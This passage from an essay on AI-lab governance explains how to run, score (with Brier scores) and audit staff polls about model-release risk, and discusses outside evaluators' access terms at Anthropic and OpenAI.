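If staff share an error about risk, it is hard to say whether they are overestimating or underestimating the risk. People who like a tool may exaggerate its benefits, and people who like a model may likewise play down its dangers. Experts can also underestimate how fast AI is changing. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected the substantial acceleration it found at Anthropic this autumn.

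The trial is much weaker evidence against asking staff about things they have seen, such as a skipped test, because a colleague can check what they report. Even though the developers' estimates were wrong, Becker and colleagues interviewed and surveyed them, and studied recordings of their screens, to help find out why the work had slowed down.

The company can also correct a steady error once it knows the error's size. If events that staff give a 10 percent chance keep happening 20 percent of the time, decision-makers can double the next 10 percent estimate. To measure the error, the company has to record the staff's estimates and whether each event happened.

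### Scoring forecasts when disasters are rare

If each release had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, a company would need about 300 releases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. It can't wait that long to learn whether its staff's estimates are accurate. The poll should therefore include a few questions about more common events whose outcomes will be known within weeks, such as a serious safeguard failure, a withdrawn feature or a reported incident.

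The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each forecast, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares:

(1/n) × Σ (p − o)²,

where p is the probability, o is the outcome and n is the number of forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

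Suppose the Model X poll asks about four events in the six weeks after release. The deciders write down their own forecasts before they see the staff's average.

| Event within six weeks of release | Staff | Deciders | Did it happen? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An outsider gets past the misuse filter and the safety team rates the failure serious | 30% | 10% | Yes |
| The company withdraws a feature for safety reasons | 10% | 5% | No |
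| The company reports an incident to a regulator | 5% | 5% | No |
| The monitoring team falls more than a week behind on its alerts | 60% | 30% | Yes |

The staff's score is

(0.7² + 0.1² + 0.05² + 0.4²) / 4 = 0.17,

and the deciders' score is 0.33. The staff did better, and the deciders would have done better to say 50 percent every time.

People get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe, and lower scores are better. Someone who believes the filter has a 30 percent chance of failing, and says so, can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. If the same person says 10 percent to sound loyal, or 50 percent to sound alarmed, the expected score is 0.25.

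Four questions are too few to prove much, though. If the filter had held and the monitoring team had kept up, the deciders would have scored 0.03 and the staff 0.12. Luck still matters a lot with 50 forecasts of 10 percent. If they are well calibrated, about five of the events should happen, but anything from two to nine would be unremarkable. A company that asks ten such questions at each of five releases a year will need a few years to learn much, and longer if one bad release causes several of the events at once.

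Differences between small probabilities also barely affect the score. If an event has a 5 percent chance, someone who says 1 percent scores only 0.0016 worse on average than someone who says 5. The company should therefore choose events that happen at least once in every ten or so releases. Skill at predicting these events may not carry over to disasters, but it is more likely to if the company asks about steps that lead to a disaster. An attacker has to get past the misuse filter before using Model X for a large break-in, so a good record of predicting filter failures is directly relevant.

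A forecast can also look wrong because the company acted on it. If staff give the filter a 60 percent chance of failing and the company repairs it before launch, the filter may work and the forecast will look too pessimistic. The company should leave such questions out of the score and record the repair as a result of the poll. It should also write down in advance what counts as a "serious" failure, and have someone outside the launch team judge whether one happened. Otherwise, managers could improve their own record by calling a failure minor.

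The company can score the average forecast of all staff, and the testers' average separately, without knowing who made each forecast.

### Signed and unsigned answers

A company can also test directly whether its staff hold back their views. It randomly splits the staff into two groups and asks both whether they would release the model. One group answers anonymously, and the other signs its answers, knowing that the people deciding on the release will see the names. Because the split is random, the two groups should hold roughly the same opinions.

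Suppose 6 of 100 signed answers and 18 of 100 unsigned ones oppose the release. The gap is 12 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 100 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 100) = 0.045,

or 4.5 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 21 points. So chance is an unlikely explanation, but the company can't tell whether signing silences a few objectors or most of them. With 50 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −1 to 25 points, so the test needs a fairly large staff.

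Fear of the deciders isn't the only thing that could produce such a gap:

- Objectors may refuse to sign at all. Suppose the company had to ask 112 people to get its 100 signed answers, while everyone in the unsigned group replied. If the 12 who refused were all objectors, 18 of 112, or 16 percent, opposed the release, which is nearly the same as in the other group. This is still suppression, but nobody gave a false answer.
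- People who sign may take more care. Some may look up the test results first and find that their worry was out of date.
- People who don't sign may exaggerate, for example because they want to slow down AI development in general and don't expect to have to defend their answer.

The organiser can partly separate these explanations by checking the reasons people give. If most of the extra unsigned objections describe real faults, signing probably kept useful warnings from the people deciding on the release. If the objections are vague or wrong, carelessness or exaggeration is more likely. The Brier score also helps, because fear should make the signed forecasts about safeguards too optimistic, while carelessness should make the unsigned forecasts less accurate on all questions, including harmless ones such as how long a test will take.

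If the signed and unsigned answers don't differ, the result is harder to interpret. Staff may feel free to object openly, or they may doubt that the unsigned form is anonymous and answer both forms as if their boss were reading.

In the example, the test would have made the deciders miss about 12 objections from the group that signed. A company should therefore run it rarely, on a minor update instead of its most dangerous model, and let everybody use the anonymous comment form as well. People may find it easier to object openly to a minor update, so the result will probably understate how much they would hold back before a big launch.

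### How a poll decays

A poll that works the first time can get worse with use, as staff lose interest and everyone learns what the answers can do.

| What goes wrong | Sign |
| --- | --- |
| Staff give up on the poll | The response rate falls from one release to the next, especially among testers |
| People fill in the form without thinking | They give the same figure for every event, or many copy the company's official estimate |
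| Wording drifts towards the result managers want | Answers become more reassuring as soon as a question changes |
| People exaggerate to stop or speed up a release | They put a disaster at 100 or 0 percent but give ordinary forecasts for everyday events |
| The deciders stop replying | More objections have no written answer on launch day |

If objectors stop answering, a falling response rate can look like rising confidence. Suppose 800 of 1,000 employees answer the first poll and 80 object, while 500 answer a later one and 30 object. Objections have fallen from 10 to 6 percent of answers, but if 50 of the 300 people who stopped answering were objectors, nobody has changed their mind. The company could have an outsider ask a small random sample of all staff why they did or didn't answer, without passing on their names.

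Identical answers are only a weak sign of carelessness, since someone may really think three events are equally likely. In its survey of technical workers, METR gave respondents penalty points for suspicious patterns. Those who entered identical figures throughout a list received two points, and METR removed only respondents with more than five. METR also listed a shorter survey first among the improvements it would make. A company that sees more identical answers should probably cut questions before discarding anyone's responses.

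The company should keep a few core questions word for word from release to release. Otherwise a manager may skew the results unintentionally, for example by deciding that "How likely is a serious safeguard failure?" sounds alarmist and changing it to "How confident are you in the safeguards?" The next result will look better, and nobody will know whether the model is safer. If the company must change a core question, it can give a random half of the staff the old version for one more round and measure how much the new wording shifts the answers. Somebody outside the launch team should approve the changes, since METR (2026) gave the framing of Anthropic's capability survey as a reason to trust its results less.

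A handful of people can move an average by exaggerating. If 190 of 200 respondents say 1 percent and ten say 100, the mean rises to about 6 percent, which would have justified a month's delay in the earlier example. Ten people who say 0 to speed up a launch would lower the mean only to 0.95 percent, but would lower a geometric mean of odds much more. The organiser shouldn't delete extreme answers, because some people sincerely hold extreme views, but can look for contradictions. For example, respondents contradict themselves if they are certain that attackers will get past the filter and cause a disaster but give the filter only a 10 percent chance of failing over the same period.

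Unanswered objections may be the earliest sign that the poll isn't working, so the company should count how many objections it answered in writing before launch and how many of those answers cited evidence.

The company should also keep a record of what each poll changed, because without one the poll could continue for years out of habit. Before the people deciding on the release see the results, they can list the concerns they already know about. Afterwards the organiser notes which concerns were new, which of them turned out to be true, and what the company did about them. If several polls in a row turn up nothing new and staff show no sign of distrusting the form, the company could reasonably shorten it or ask fewer people.

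### What an outside auditor should see

The people who run a poll can also choose its wording, its pooling method and the sentence that summarises it for the public, so somebody independent should be able to check all three. An auditor would need:

- every version of the questionnaire and invitation, with the date of each change;
- the number of people the company invited and the number who answered, for each group;
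- all the answers from every round, with comments in the form that each respondent allowed;
- the rules for pooling answers and triggering a review, with proof that the company set them before the poll opened;
- the summary that the executives and the board received, and the one the company published;
- the deciders' written answers, with notes of the meetings where they discussed the result;
- the record of forecasts and outcomes, and the incident reports behind it.

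The auditor should also inspect how the host stores the answers, to confirm that nobody can trace them to individual staff, but doesn't need to know who gave which answer.

Much of this is ordinary audit material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors of AI companies see internal risk assessments, incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs, and interview staff where documents lack detail. It suggests protecting secrets by having auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that wide access can be dangerous when it includes model weights, but an audit of a poll doesn't need them. The most sensitive material in the poll is likely to be a comment describing an unrepaired flaw, and the auditor can read that comment on site.

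Comparing the private and public summaries matters because a company can be more candid in one than in the other. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports such a difference in how candid Anthropic was about its speed-up in August.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, an outside evaluator, read employee surveys at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees during an 11-week study this autumn. That was much more access than reviewers had in October for another part of the August Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. In the longer study, METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, and it had the right to disclose whether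 its findings depended on evidence that Anthropic had redacted. An auditor of a staff poll should have at least that right. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. This would spare them one of the pressures on the staff who answer the poll.

OpenAI's current terms for outside evaluators would make a staff poll harder to audit. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under a condition quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish anything based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say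 so. This protects the company from rumours, but an auditor who heard from five engineers that a manager had softened a question would need OpenAI's attestation or independent evidence, such as the old draft, before publishing that. This is a good reason to give auditors every draft from the start.

Other parts of OpenAI's arrangements would suit a poll. Under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit Transluce takes no payment, will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will send its unredacted findings to the board's safety committee. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the same rule covered polls, the public would learn nothing about a poll held before a model was widely used inside the company, when staff may be the only people outside the leadership who know the model exists. The company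 could at least let the auditor say publicly that the poll took place, how many people answered, and whether the decision-makers replied to the objections.
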